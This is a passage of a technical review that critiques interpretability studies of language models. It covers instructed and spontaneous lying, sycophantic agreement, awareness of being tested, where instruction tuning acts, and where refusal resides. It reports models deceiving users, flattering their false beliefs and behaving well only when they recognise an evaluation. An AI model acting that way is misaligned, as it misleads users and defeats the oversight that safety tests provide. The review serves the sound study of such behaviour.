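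The rotation is not specific to lying. On a scale from 0 to 2, it scored 1.45 for lying and 1.40 when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from the viewpoint of someone sitting across the table. That task involves no deception, but the model does have to reverse an answer it could otherwise read from the prompt. The researchers also describe a rotation when they told the model to agree with a user's mistakes, but it was no larger than shuffled labels would produce (p = 0.632).

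### A null result on wrong answers

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (March 2026), Marín used single-layer patching on a model that had not been told to lie and found no comparable site. Marín added either a correct or an incorrect continuation to each of 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, then copied the residual stream at one layer from the correct run into the incorrect one and measured how far the correct token's logit recovered.

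In LLaMA-2 13B, average recovery was close to 0 at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it was between 0.16 and 0.23, with a standard deviation of nearly 1. A third model recovered fully at every layer, including the first. Marín attributes this to a fault in the code, so the July revision bases the null result on two models.

Marín argues that this result counts against the simplest account, in which one layer restores the correct answer. But a localised mechanism could escape a single-layer patch, so the result does not show that the process is spread over many layers. Testing for such a mechanism would require patching several consecutive layers together or intervening on particular directions. It is also unclear whether the models were rejecting a wrong answer or just continuing from the text they had been given. A third run with an unrelated token would help distinguish these possibilities.

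A more basic problem is that Marín describes each continuation as a single token, but the examples in the appendix are whole sentences. If the two runs differ only in the last token, copying that token's whole residual stream from the correct run makes all later computation identical to that run. Recovery should then be 1 at every layer, and a value near 0 would suggest a faulty patch. If the continuations are whole sentences, the runs differ at many positions, and patching only one would leave most of the wrong answer in place. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the null result is weak evidence about how models process wrong answers, and it does not contradict the results on instructed lying.

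### Following an instruction to lie

Deceiving someone means trying to give them a false belief for some purpose. A model told to give wrong answers can do so without such a purpose, and its willingness to follow that instruction is a poor guide to how often it deceives without it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that, in one setting, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases when lying was useful but not instructed, and in 87.50% when told to lie. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the figures were 53.12% and 85.94%. The prompts with the instruction also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction may not account for all of the difference.

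A useful control would keep the reversed answers but remove the deception, by openly telling the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. If patching honest activations into the 46 heads also undid this reversal, the heads would be involved in following the instruction, not in deception in particular. Campbell and colleagues tried such a prompt, but the model mostly failed to follow it. Its accuracy on science statements stayed between 81.1% and 91.2%, so there was little reversal for a patch to undo.

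The best control for separating deception from instruction-reading is to use the same prompt for the honest and the deceptive run, with no instruction to lie. *The Point of No Return* does this by sampling repeatedly from one prompt until a model has produced both honest and deceptive continuations. The researchers chose attention heads using a card game where bluffing was useful, then tested them in four other settings, including car sales and job negotiations. Depending on the model, patching these heads reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by between 30.7% and 77.3%, again well above the effect of patching random heads. Because the prompts were identical, differences in the instructions cannot explain the effect. However, the test still measured only the probability of a prepared sentence. When one model wrote freely, steering its chosen heads for the first 50 tokens reduced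 deception from 63.0% to 51.9%.

We don't yet know whether heads chosen under an instruction to lie also control lies told without one. Yang and colleagues studied uninstructed lies in role-play, for example by a car salesman asked about a rigged emissions test. They found a similar rotation, and a classifier trained on instructed runs could tell honest, lying and control runs apart with 68% accuracy (chance is 33%). But they did not patch heads in these runs. Huan and colleagues made a simulated salesperson more honest by adding a trained direction at layers 10 to 15. This shows that those layers can control uninstructed lies, but not that the same heads normally produce them.

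Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that such directions transfer in Llama-3.1-70B. A direction derived from instructed lies turned 96.6% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 86.2% for a direction derived from spontaneous lies and 35% for random directions. Yet the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular at layer 35, just above the steered layers, when measured at the token that gave the most effective directions. Two largely different directions can apparently suppress the same behaviour, so the transfer does not show that both kinds of lie share a mechanism.

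Some heads may instead carry information that honest answers and lies both need. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked heads by how much their outputs changed in different tasks. In seven models, the top heads for instructed lying included 25% to 74% of the top heads for agreeing with a user's false belief. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the heads shared between this second task and judging false statements raised agreement from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed. These heads seem to carry a signal that a claim is wrong, which makes the model less likely to agree with it. Removing them therefore makes the model less honest, the opposite of the effect of removing Huan and colleagues' heads. In a 70-billion-parameter model, patching the shared heads restored the behaviour, while patching random heads did not. Ablating the shared heads did not remove the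 behaviour, so they were sufficient for it but not necessary.

### Awareness of being tested

AI companies have intervened on the related property of a model's awareness that it is being tested, because safety results are misleading if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. For Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers steered the model along directions associated with evaluations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this made the model mention being tested less often. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, subtracting one such direction raised a measure of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%.

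Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) continues this work. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the researchers looked for internal signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, then examined whether suppressing those signs changed its behaviour. This tests whether a representation influences what the model does. To locate that influence in particular layers, the researchers would also have to show that the same intervention fails in other layers.

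## Activations and weights moved from instruction-tuned to base models

The experiments on lying gave one model two different instructions. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version instead keeps the prompt the same and changes the weights. Instruction tuning is the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and knowing where in the network it takes effect could help developers decide which layers to check or retrain. Two studies of Llama models located the effect at different depths, in large part because they copied different things from the tuned model into the base model. One copied activations and singled out a middle layer, while the other copied weights and singled out neurons in the early layers.

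### A middle layer in a small Llama

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. The test material was 80 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which human annotators had marked one reply to each prompt as better. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the measure is the margin

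$$m=\log p(y^+|x)-\log p(y^-|x)$$

Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the tuned model's, let the remaining layers run, and recorded the change in the margin. Repeated for every layer, this replacement had the largest effect in a narrow band of middle layers and little effect in early or late ones. When Chaudhury mixed the two models' states, the effect grew with the tuned model's share. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts through a "mid-layer bottleneck".

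A regression appears to narrow the band to one layer. For each pair of replies, Chaudhury measured how far apart the two models' states were at each layer, then used these 16 distances to predict the effect of patching. The method, LASSO, solves

$$\min_w\ \|Y-Xw\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

where $X$ holds the distances, $Y$ the effects and $w$ one coefficient per layer. The penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$ pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, −0.18.

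The negative coefficient fits poorly with the paper's description of it as a link to "reward gain", because it means that the margin improved less on pairs where tuning had moved the layer-8 states further. The regression is also a poor way to single out a layer. Each layer passes on what earlier layers have added, so distances at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, and LASSO often keeps one of several such predictors and drops the rest. With only 80 pairs, it could easily have selected layer 7 or layer 10 on a different sample.

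Chaudhury also argues that the effect needs only a few directions. A singular value decomposition split the tuned activations at layer 9 into components ordered by strength, and patching in the four strongest gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. These four components account for about 15% of the variance according to the text, but 0.986 according to the table. The result would be striking if 15% is correct, because a small part of the state would carry the whole effect. If the figure is instead 98.6%, the reduced patch is almost the same as the full one and should have the same effect. Either way, the result does not show that the change made by tuning is low-rank, because Chaudhury decomposed the tuned states rather than their difference from the base states.

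An average effect of 160 is also implausibly large. If it is a change in the margin, the patch multiplied the odds of the preferred reply by $e^{160}$. In a variant of the experiment, states that the tuned model produced while reading the preferred reply raised the margin, and states from the rejected reply lowered it. Chaudhury takes this as evidence of a directed reward signal, but such states also contain information about the words of the reply. If they replace the base model's states while it scores the other reply, they will make the reply they came from more likely, regardless of what tuning changed. This could explain the large effect, and patching in the base model's own states from the preferred reply would test that explanation.

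The reported controls do not address that problem. Chaudhury found almost no effect from patching in random noise or the base model's own states on the same text. Noise lacks the structure of real activations, so a better control would use states from a model fine-tuned on something unrelated to preferences.

It is also unclear what kind of tuning the experiment studied. A figure caption labels the tuned model "DPO", after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones. But according to the methods section, the model went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. The distinction matters because the paper's general claim is about preference tuning.

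### Patching a layer stitches two models together

Even with a large sample and consistent figures, this kind of patch could not credit the effect to layer 8. Let $T_i$ and $B_i$ stand for layer $i$ of the tuned and base models. Each takes the residual stream at all token positions and returns an updated version. If $e_T(x)$ is the stream entering the tuned model's first layer, its state after layer $l$ is

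$$h_l^T=T_l\circ\cdots\circ T_0\,(e_T(x))$$

Replacing the base model's stream with $h_l^T$ at every position means that the remaining layers compute

$$B_{15}\circ\cdots\circ B_{l+1}(h_l^T)=B_{15}\circ\cdots\circ B_{l+1}\circ T_l\circ\cdots\circ T_0\,(e_T(x))$$

The layers after $l$ receive only the patched activations as input, so the patched run is identical to a run of a stitched model made of the tuned model's layers 0 to $l$ and the base model's later layers. Patching "layer 8" therefore tests layers 0 to 8 of the tuned model together. If tuning had changed only layer 3, patches after layers 3, 8 and 12 would all transfer the entire change.

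Subtracting the effect at layer $l-1$ from the effect at layer $l$ gives a fairer estimate of what layer $l$ adds, because the two stitched models differ only in whether that layer's weights come from the tuned or the base model. This estimate applies only when the layers below come from the tuned model and the layers above come from the base model.

The equivalence also makes the reported weakness of late layers puzzling. After layer 15, the only parts of the base model left are the final rescaling and the matrix that produces the logits, so a patch there should nearly reproduce the tuned model. If the patch covers every position and still has little effect, the tuned model's margin must be close to the base model's, and the peak at the middle layers comes from hybrids that favour the preferred replies more than either original model does. The paper's tables give neither model's unpatched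 margin, so readers cannot check this or calculate a recovery score.

A hybrid can overshoot the tuned model. In one of the two model pairs in *Represented but misread*, patching tuned states into the base model at layer 12 lowered its score to −0.48, compared with −0.04 for the tuned model.

In Chaudhury's reverse experiment, copying base states into the tuned model barely changed the margin. Chaudhury interprets this as a one-way flow of alignment information, but it is also a problem for the bottleneck. If the preference had to pass through the tuned model's middle-layer states, replacing them should have removed it. As before, the patched model is equivalent to one with base layers up to the patch and tuned layers after it, so either the two margins were similar to begin with, or the later tuned layers can produce the preference from base states.

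### Early and late tuned layers together

A more informative design runs all four combinations of early and late layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, did this for five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, dividing each at about 60% of its depth. The measure $Y$ is the logit of the tuned model's next token minus that of the base model's, at the first point where their choices differ. With $U$ for the early layers, $L$ for the late layers, and subscripts $T$ and $B$ for tuned and base, the interaction is

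$$C=\big[Y(U_T,L_T)-Y(U_T,L_B)\big]-\big[Y(U_B,L_T)-Y(U_B,L_B)\big]$$

Tuned late layers had an average effect of 2.439 logits after tuned early layers (the first bracket) and 0.759 logits after base early layers (the second), giving an interaction of 1.680 logits. More than two thirds of their effect in the tuned model therefore depended on input from the tuned early layers. An experiment that changed only the tuned model's late layers would attribute the full 2.439 logits to them.

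The pattern depends on the training. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, late layers added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed their own, so their effect hardly depended on earlier tuning. Zhou then trained pairs of adapters to give identical replies in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One adapter in each pair was trained with ordinary instructions requesting the format, and the other with made-up codes. The codes raised the interaction between early and late layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two models can therefore learn the same replies while dividing the computation differently between early and late layers, so the replies alone do not show at what depth the behaviour resides.

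Patching only some token positions is not exactly equivalent to using a stitched model, because the base model's states remain at the other positions. In the OLMo 2 pair, *Represented but misread* reports that tuned states at the positions of the text being judged transferred nothing at any layer. Tuned states at the positions after the text moved the base model's score from −0.12 to −0.50 at layer 12, exactly matching the tuned model's score. This narrows down the positions involved, but each patched state still contains whatever earlier tuned layers contributed to it.

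In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) moved only keys and values, the vectors attention heads use to get information from earlier tokens. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, then had each base model generate answers using the tuned model's keys and values for the prompt. Habits such as answering in German or refusing every request generally transferred, but skills such as extracting records as JSON mostly did not, because they depended on the tuned weights during generation. Patching prompt activations could therefore locate a habit but fail to locate a skill learned with the same training method.

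### Weight transplants and the anchor direction

Sun and colleagues transplanted weights one head or neuron at a time to find out which ones produce a tuned model's behaviour. They took their test behaviours from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing a whole reply in capital letters. Following such an instruction takes many tokens, so they used an internal measure instead of the next token's logit. Researchers have also applied this transplant method to refusal.

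They ran the tuned model on each prompt with the instruction, $x_i^+$, and without it, $x_i^-$. At each layer, they averaged the differences in the residual stream $z_l$ at a fixed token position:

$$v^{(l)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[z_l(x_i^+)-z_l(x_i^-)\right]$$

The content of the prompt largely cancels out, leaving a direction associated with the instruction. They then steered the base model with the direction from each layer and kept the layer where steering was most effective at making the model follow the instruction. By default, this anchor layer was layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B. The direction at this layer is the anchor direction $v$, and the anchor score $F(M,x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and the state that model $M$ produces at this layer on prompt $x$.

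Let $M_c$ be the base model with the tuned weights of component $c$. The restoration score is a recovery score that uses the anchor score as its measure:

$$E_w(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_c,x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

For comparison, Sun and colleagues calculated the same score after copying the component's activations instead of its weights.

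Testing every neuron in this way is slow, and in the 13-billion-parameter model it took the equivalent of about 20 days. A first-order approximation took 28 seconds. It multiplies the change that tuning made to each weight by the slope of the anchor score with respect to that weight:

$$F(M_c,x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)\approx\sum_{p\in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{\partial\theta_p}$$

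If tuning raised a weight by 0.02 and the slope is 3, that weight contributes 0.06. Dividing the sum of these contributions by the same gap as before gives an approximate restoration score. The slopes come from the base model, so the estimate can fail when the changes are large or when several changes matter only in combination.

The approximation agreed with the exact method on about two thirds of the top 20 heads in all three models. For the top 1,000 neurons, agreement was 80% in the smallest model, 53% in the middle one and 49% in the largest. The researchers used the approximation to rank neurons in their main analyses and ran the exact test only in a limited number of cases. The lists of important neurons in the larger models are therefore rough, but transplanting a listed group later still tests that group directly.

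The analysis covers six IFEval tasks: avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the reply into sections, using quotation marks, highlighting a set number of sections and writing in capitals. Sun and colleagues dropped the other tasks because their steering directions were too weak to serve as reliable anchors. The results therefore apply to instructions that a single direction in the middle or later layers can largely control. They may not apply to behaviours without such a direction, which might also be less localised.

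### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

Activation patching and weight transplants selected different components. On the capital-letters task, patching tended to select attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while transplants tended to select neurons in the early layers. Sun and colleagues describe the direct overlap between the two sets as limited but do not quantify it.

They then tested the selected heads and neurons as groups. When they ablated a few of the heads chosen by patching, the tuned model became much worse at following the instruction, but transplanting those heads into the base model restored little of the ability. Ablating the early neurons chosen by weight transplants did more damage, and transplanting them restored considerably more. The selected heads are therefore necessary but far from sufficient. Ablation and restoration results commonly differ in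 this way.

From these results, Sun and colleagues propose a sequence of source, routing and execution. In this account, early neurons respond to the instruction and add a signal to the residual stream, middle-layer heads gather the signal and carry it to where it is used, and later neurons turn it into text. The routing stage fits a separate finding that the important heads in the tuned model attend much more to the words of the instruction than the same heads do in the base model.

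The test of the execution stage compared each altered model's next-token probabilities with those of the tuned model. Later neurons were again both necessary and fairly effective at restoring the behaviour, whereas later heads restored little. Ablating later neurons reduced performance gradually, while ablating enough of the early ones caused a sudden collapse. The important neurons also differed between tasks. Transplanting the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction, so the early layers do not seem to contain a general mechanism for following instructions.

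To link the early neurons to the heads, the researchers took the 20 heads that patching had ranked highest and traced the 200 neurons that most supported each one. They then measured how much these neurons overlapped with those that weight transplants had selected directly, and averaged the results over the six tasks.

| Model | Best-matching head | Average over the top 5 heads | Average over all 20 heads |
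|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 49.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 50.5% | 36.5% |

Two random sets of 200 neurons would hardly overlap, since a single layer of the smallest model has 8,192. But the two rankings are not independent. Both multiply the same weight changes by slopes derived from the same anchor score, so neurons that rank high in one are likely to rank high in the other. Tracing neurons from randomly chosen heads would show how much overlap the method produces by itself.

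The contrast between heads and neurons also results partly from the test's design. A head that scores well because its activation carries signals from earlier tuned layers will restore little when its weights receive the base model's input instead. This supports the distinction between routing and storage, but it does not mean that patching was a poor selection method for its own purpose.

Another, less obvious bias is that Sun and colleagues transplanted all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because heads in the newer Llama models share their keys and values. The value weights determine what a head picks up from each token, so if tuning changed them, the transplant omitted those changes.

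The researchers also restored equal percentages of heads and neurons, but in Llama-3.2-3B a given percentage of neurons contains four times as many weights as the same percentage of heads, which could explain some of the neurons' advantage. Comparing the two selection methods at the same percentage avoids most of this problem. When the researchers transplanted the top 5% of heads and neurons chosen by each method, those chosen by weight transplants consistently recovered more performance on the IFEval tasks. This test still favours the method that selects components by the effect of their weights, but it measured performance from the text the models wrote rather than from the anchor score.

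The restoration scores also helped merge several fine-tuned models into one. When each component's weights came mainly from the model in which it had scored highest, the merged models had the best average performance in three of four combinations. Merging coding and instruction-following models this way gave an average of 37.75, compared with 34.53 for the next-best method. The study had no control with shuffled scores, so some of the gain may come from merging component by component, whatever the scores are.

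Early source neurons could also explain a middle-layer peak like the one Chaudhury found. If early neurons write a signal and middle heads gather it, a patch in the middle of the network transfers the result of both steps. The middle layers would then be a good place to control behaviour even if many of the decisive weight changes were earlier. However, Chaudhury studied general preferences in a smaller model, while Sun and colleagues studied formatting instructions, so the two sets of results may have different explanations.

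### Preference training in blocks of layers

Instead of comparing two finished models, researchers can train a base model on preferences in only part of its depth. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, did this with LoRA adapters on attention matrices, using DPO and 10,000 pairs of replies. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

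where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\beta$ sets the scale and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets also appears in IPO, but DPO has no fixed target for it. Before training, the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log\tfrac12$, or 0.693. Lower values mean that the model has moved towards the preferred replies.

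Chen and colleagues trained adapters three times in each of eight overlapping blocks of layers and measured the loss on new prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the loss was 0.692 for layers 0 to 8, 0.675 for layers 13 to 21 and 0.685 for layers 19 to 27. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the lowest loss was 0.656, for layers 6 to 16, and the loss for the last 11 layers was 0.682. Several neighbouring blocks did almost as well as the best one in each model, so the results favour a broad middle region and don't identify a special layer.

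The researchers also included a control with the same number of trainable weights spread over every layer. Training the middle third gave a lower loss than this control in both models, by 0.0086 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0057 in Llama, but it did not reliably produce better replies. In Llama, two other language models acting as judges both chose the control's replies more often, by 7.6 and 8.3 percentage points. In Qwen, one judge chose the middle third's replies more often, by 8.1 points, and the other judge's difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

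Another experiment trained adapters in every layer, then switched off those in one region. This tests which adapters the trained model uses, whereas training a single block tests where the model can learn. The table gives the rise in loss and the change in a language model's 1-to-5 rating of the replies. Asterisks mark effects whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Adapters switched off | Rise in loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Change in rating, Qwen2.5-7B | Rise in loss, Llama-3.1-8B | Change in rating, Llama-3.1-8B |
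|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | −0.0006 | −0.10 | 0.0110 | −0.45* |
| Middle third | 0.0124* | 0.00 | 0.0157* | −0.03 |
| Late third | 0.0038* | +0.07 | 0.0021 | +0.02 |
| Layers 9 to 19 | not tested | not tested | 0.0207* | −0.26* |

The middle of the network matters most in both models when measured by loss. In Llama, however, the early third matters most for the quality of the replies, and switching off the middle third makes almost no difference to it. A researcher would therefore locate the effects of preference training in different parts of the network depending on the measure used. The loss is calculated on prepared replies, while the ratings cover everything the model writes, including faults that the preference pairs may never test. The ratings come from a single training run, so they are less certain than the losses in the block comparison.

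The boundaries of a block can matter as much as its general depth. Llama's middle third, layers 11 to 21, shares nine of its 11 layers with the block from 9 to 19. Yet switching off the middle third lowered the rating by only 0.03, while switching off the other block lowered it by 0.26. Layers 9 and 10 may be especially important, or the adapters in layers 20 and 21 may do harm when the ones before them are switched off. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

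Chen and colleagues also kept the adapters in one third of the layers and switched off the rest. In Llama, keeping only the early, middle or late third preserved 50%, 65% or 13% of the improvement in loss, respectively. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the thirds evidently overlap in what they contribute, and the figures cannot be shares of the improvement stored in each.

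## Refusal transplanted from safety-trained to base models

Sun and colleagues used weight transplants to restore small formatting habits, such as writing in capitals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used them to transfer refusal of harmful requests, copying weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. They concluded that refusal resides mainly in MLP weights, especially those in layers 8 to 11. Their experiments show that a transplant can transfer refusal, but the evidence for where it resides is weaker, because MLP blocks contain most of a model's weights and transplanting layers 8 to 11 worked only slightly better than transplanting other layers.

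### Two pairs of models

The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model that reasons step by step, and RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after training on about 15,000 safety examples. These examples included direct harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's refusals. The second pair is Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-trained version of it.

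Zong and colleagues call the first member of each pair the base model, although the DeepSeek model had already been fine-tuned for reasoning. They describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a descendant of Llama's instruct version. If the recipient was the plain pretrained Llama, the transplants in that pair carried general instruction tuning as well as safety training.

The researchers built some hybrids by replacing all the attention weights or all the MLP weights of the base model with those of the safety-trained model. In other hybrids they replaced both kinds, but only in the first, middle or last five layers or in one half of the network. They then transplanted MLP weights in blocks of four layers, one block at a time and in combination.

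The harmful prompts in the tests were ones that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered, with up to 30 taken from each of three benchmarks. The harmless prompts were also ones that only the safety-trained model refused. The largest test used the first pair of models, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Weights taken from RealSafe | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
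|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| First, middle or last five layers | 8 each | 0 each |
| MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

Because of the filter, these counts are roughly recovery scores. RealSafe had refused all 100 harmful prompts and the base model none, so 61 refusals correspond to a score of 0.61. RealSafe had also wrongly refused every prompt in the harmless set, so the 33 refusals there do not mean that the hybrid would refuse a third of ordinary harmless requests. The MLP transplant carried over about three fifths of RealSafe's correct refusals and a third of its mistakes.

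The low scores may partly reflect chance and a difference in token limits. The models' outputs were partly random, so a base model that answered a prompt during filtering might refuse it on a second try. The filtering runs also stopped after 1,200 tokens, while the hybrids had 2,000, and a model that reasons at length may not reach its refusal within the shorter limit. Four very different hybrids each refused 8 harmful prompts, which could be close to what the unmodified base model would do under the same conditions, but Zong and colleagues do not report that baseline.

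Even at face value, the table is evidence against refusal residing entirely in one kind of weight. If the attention and MLP hybrids had refused no prompts in common, they would have covered only 69 of the 100 between them. At least 31 of RealSafe's refusals therefore depended on both kinds of weight together, or on weights of neither kind, such as the token embeddings.

### Counting the weights

The contrast between 61 and 8 looks decisive until one counts the weights. Let $d$ be the length of the residual stream vector, $k$ the combined length of a layer's keys at one token position, and $m$ the number of neurons in its MLP block. In both architectures, the attention block has two matrices of size $d\times d$ and two of size $d\times k$, while the MLP block has three of size $d\times m$. The ratio of MLP weights to attention weights is therefore

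$$\frac{3dm}{2d^2+2dk}=\frac{3m}{2(d+k)}$$

For the Qwen architecture, $d$ is 3,584, $k$ is 512 and $m$ is 18,944, which gives a ratio of 6.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, the values are 4,096, 1,024 and 14,336, and the ratio is 4.2. The MLP transplant in the first pair therefore replaced almost seven times as many weights as the attention transplant. It produced 7.6 times as many refusals.

The four-layer blocks allow a fairer comparison between MLP and attention weights, because in the Qwen architecture one block has about 815 million MLP weights and all 28 layers together have about 822 million attention weights. The next table gives refusals in the first pair on the three original sets of 30 harmful prompts.

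| Weights taken from RealSafe | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| MLP, layers 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| MLP, layers 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| MLP, layers 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| MLP, layers 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| MLP, layers 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| MLP, layers 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
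| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 63 |

With the number of weights matched, attention did better than every MLP block except layers 8 to 11. In the test with 100 prompts, attention produced 8 refusals, again within the range of 4 to 13 for single blocks. These results give no evidence that an MLP weight in this model matters more for refusal than an attention weight.

The Llama pair supports the MLP claim somewhat better. Its MLP transplant produced 42 refusals out of 90 and its attention transplant produced 5, a larger gap than the ratio of 4.2 would suggest. But attention has nearly as many weights as two MLP blocks, and the best pairs of blocks the researchers found produced only 7 refusals in total.

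Matching the number of weights is still a rough control, since it does not match how much safety training changed them.

### The lead of layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues used greedy selection to look for the best combination of MLP blocks to transplant. They tried each block in the base model, kept the one that produced the most refusals, then tried each remaining block alongside it, and repeated this until they had transplanted every block. They ran a separate search for each pair of models on each of the three benchmarks. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which is their main evidence that refusal is concentrated there.

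The margins were very small. In the first pair, layers 8 to 11 produced one more refusal than the next-best block on both TwinPrompt and AdvBench, and tied with four other blocks on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, all eight blocks tied on SGXSTest with no refusals. On the other two datasets, layers 8 to 11 produced 2 and 1 refusals out of 30, compared with 1 and 0 for the next-best block. The researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers, such as vague replies with no harmful information, but did not report those counts.

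Their results also suggest that a lead of one refusal is well within chance variation. In a later test, they used the block order from each benchmark's search and measured refusals on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. In the first pair, all three orders produce the same model once all seven blocks are in place, yet that model refused 3 prompts under two of the orders and 6 under the third.

Layers 8 to 11 may still have a real but small advantage. If every block had the same chance of winning, a single block would come first in all four untied searches only about once in 450 tries. Layers 8 to 11 also came first in the larger test, though they barely beat layers 20 to 23, by 13 refusals to 11. But since they transferred only 13 of the 100 refusals on their own, the results fall far short of showing that refusal resides there.

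Transplanting half of the layers at a time gave opposite results in the two model pairs. In the RealSafe pair, tested with 100 prompts, the second half transferred nearly twice as many refusals as the first, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred 30 refusals out of 90 and the second half transferred 2. Zong and colleagues did not test whether RealSafe still refuses when its layers 8 to 11 are given the base model's weights, so they cannot say whether those layers are necessary for refusal.

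Targeted changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards. Zong and colleagues suggest this is partly because refusal is concentrated in a few weights. Their transplants do not test that explanation, because they only add refusal rather than remove it.

### Blocks whose effects do not add up

In the larger test, the greedy search produced 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and 61 refusals as the number of transplanted blocks rose from one to seven. Adding layers 16 to 19 to the first block, layers 8 to 11, raised the total by 16, although layers 16 to 19 had produced at most 7 refusals alone. Adding layers 4 to 7 as the fifth block raised the total by only 2, although they had produced 8 alone. Adding the last block, layers 0 to 3, lowered the total by 3.

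Two blocks can produce a refusal together that neither produces alone, even if they act independently, because a refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score rises above zero, and the score for one prompt starts at −3. If each block adds 2, either one alone leaves the score at −1 and the model doesn't refuse, but both together raise it to 1 and the model does. Measuring the logits of a refusal, as well as counting refusals, would help distinguish this threshold effect from a real interaction between blocks.

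A fall in the count needs another explanation. The last block may work against refusal, either in any combination or only alongside certain others. Single-block tests cannot reveal such a block, because a base model that already answers every test prompt has no refusals to remove. The fall may also be due to chance, since a change from 64 to 61 is small for models that sample their replies, and keeping the best score at each step of the search favours lucky results.

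Some falls in the original searches were larger. On TwinPrompt, refusals in the first pair fell from 24 with six blocks to 19 with all seven. On SGXSTest, refusals in the Llama pair fell from 8 to 4 when the seventh of eight blocks was added. Refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches, but different blocks caused the falls, so no single block seems to reduce refusals everywhere. Some of these falls probably reflect real interactions, but nobody has repeated the runs to find out which.

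Zong and colleagues suggest that a partial transplant can be better than a complete one, with more correct refusals and fewer mistaken ones. In the first pair on TwinPrompt, the six-block hybrid refused 9 of 30 harmless prompts and the full MLP hybrid refused 11. The benefit appears clearer in the larger test, but its two best results come from different hybrids. The one with 64 correct refusals left out layers 0 to 3. The one with 23 harmless refusals, compared with 33 for seven blocks, left out layers 16 to 19 and came from a separate search on harmless prompts.

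### The original safety layers

The idea that a few middle layers are responsible for refusal predates these transplants. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reached it in two steps, the first of which compared a model's internal states at the last token of different prompts. In early layers, an ordinary prompt and a malicious one produced states about as similar as those of two ordinary prompts. In the middle layers, the states of the ordinary and malicious prompts became less similar than those of two ordinary prompts. According to Baek's slides on the study, the pretrained versions of the models showed no such gap, so it seems to come from safety training.

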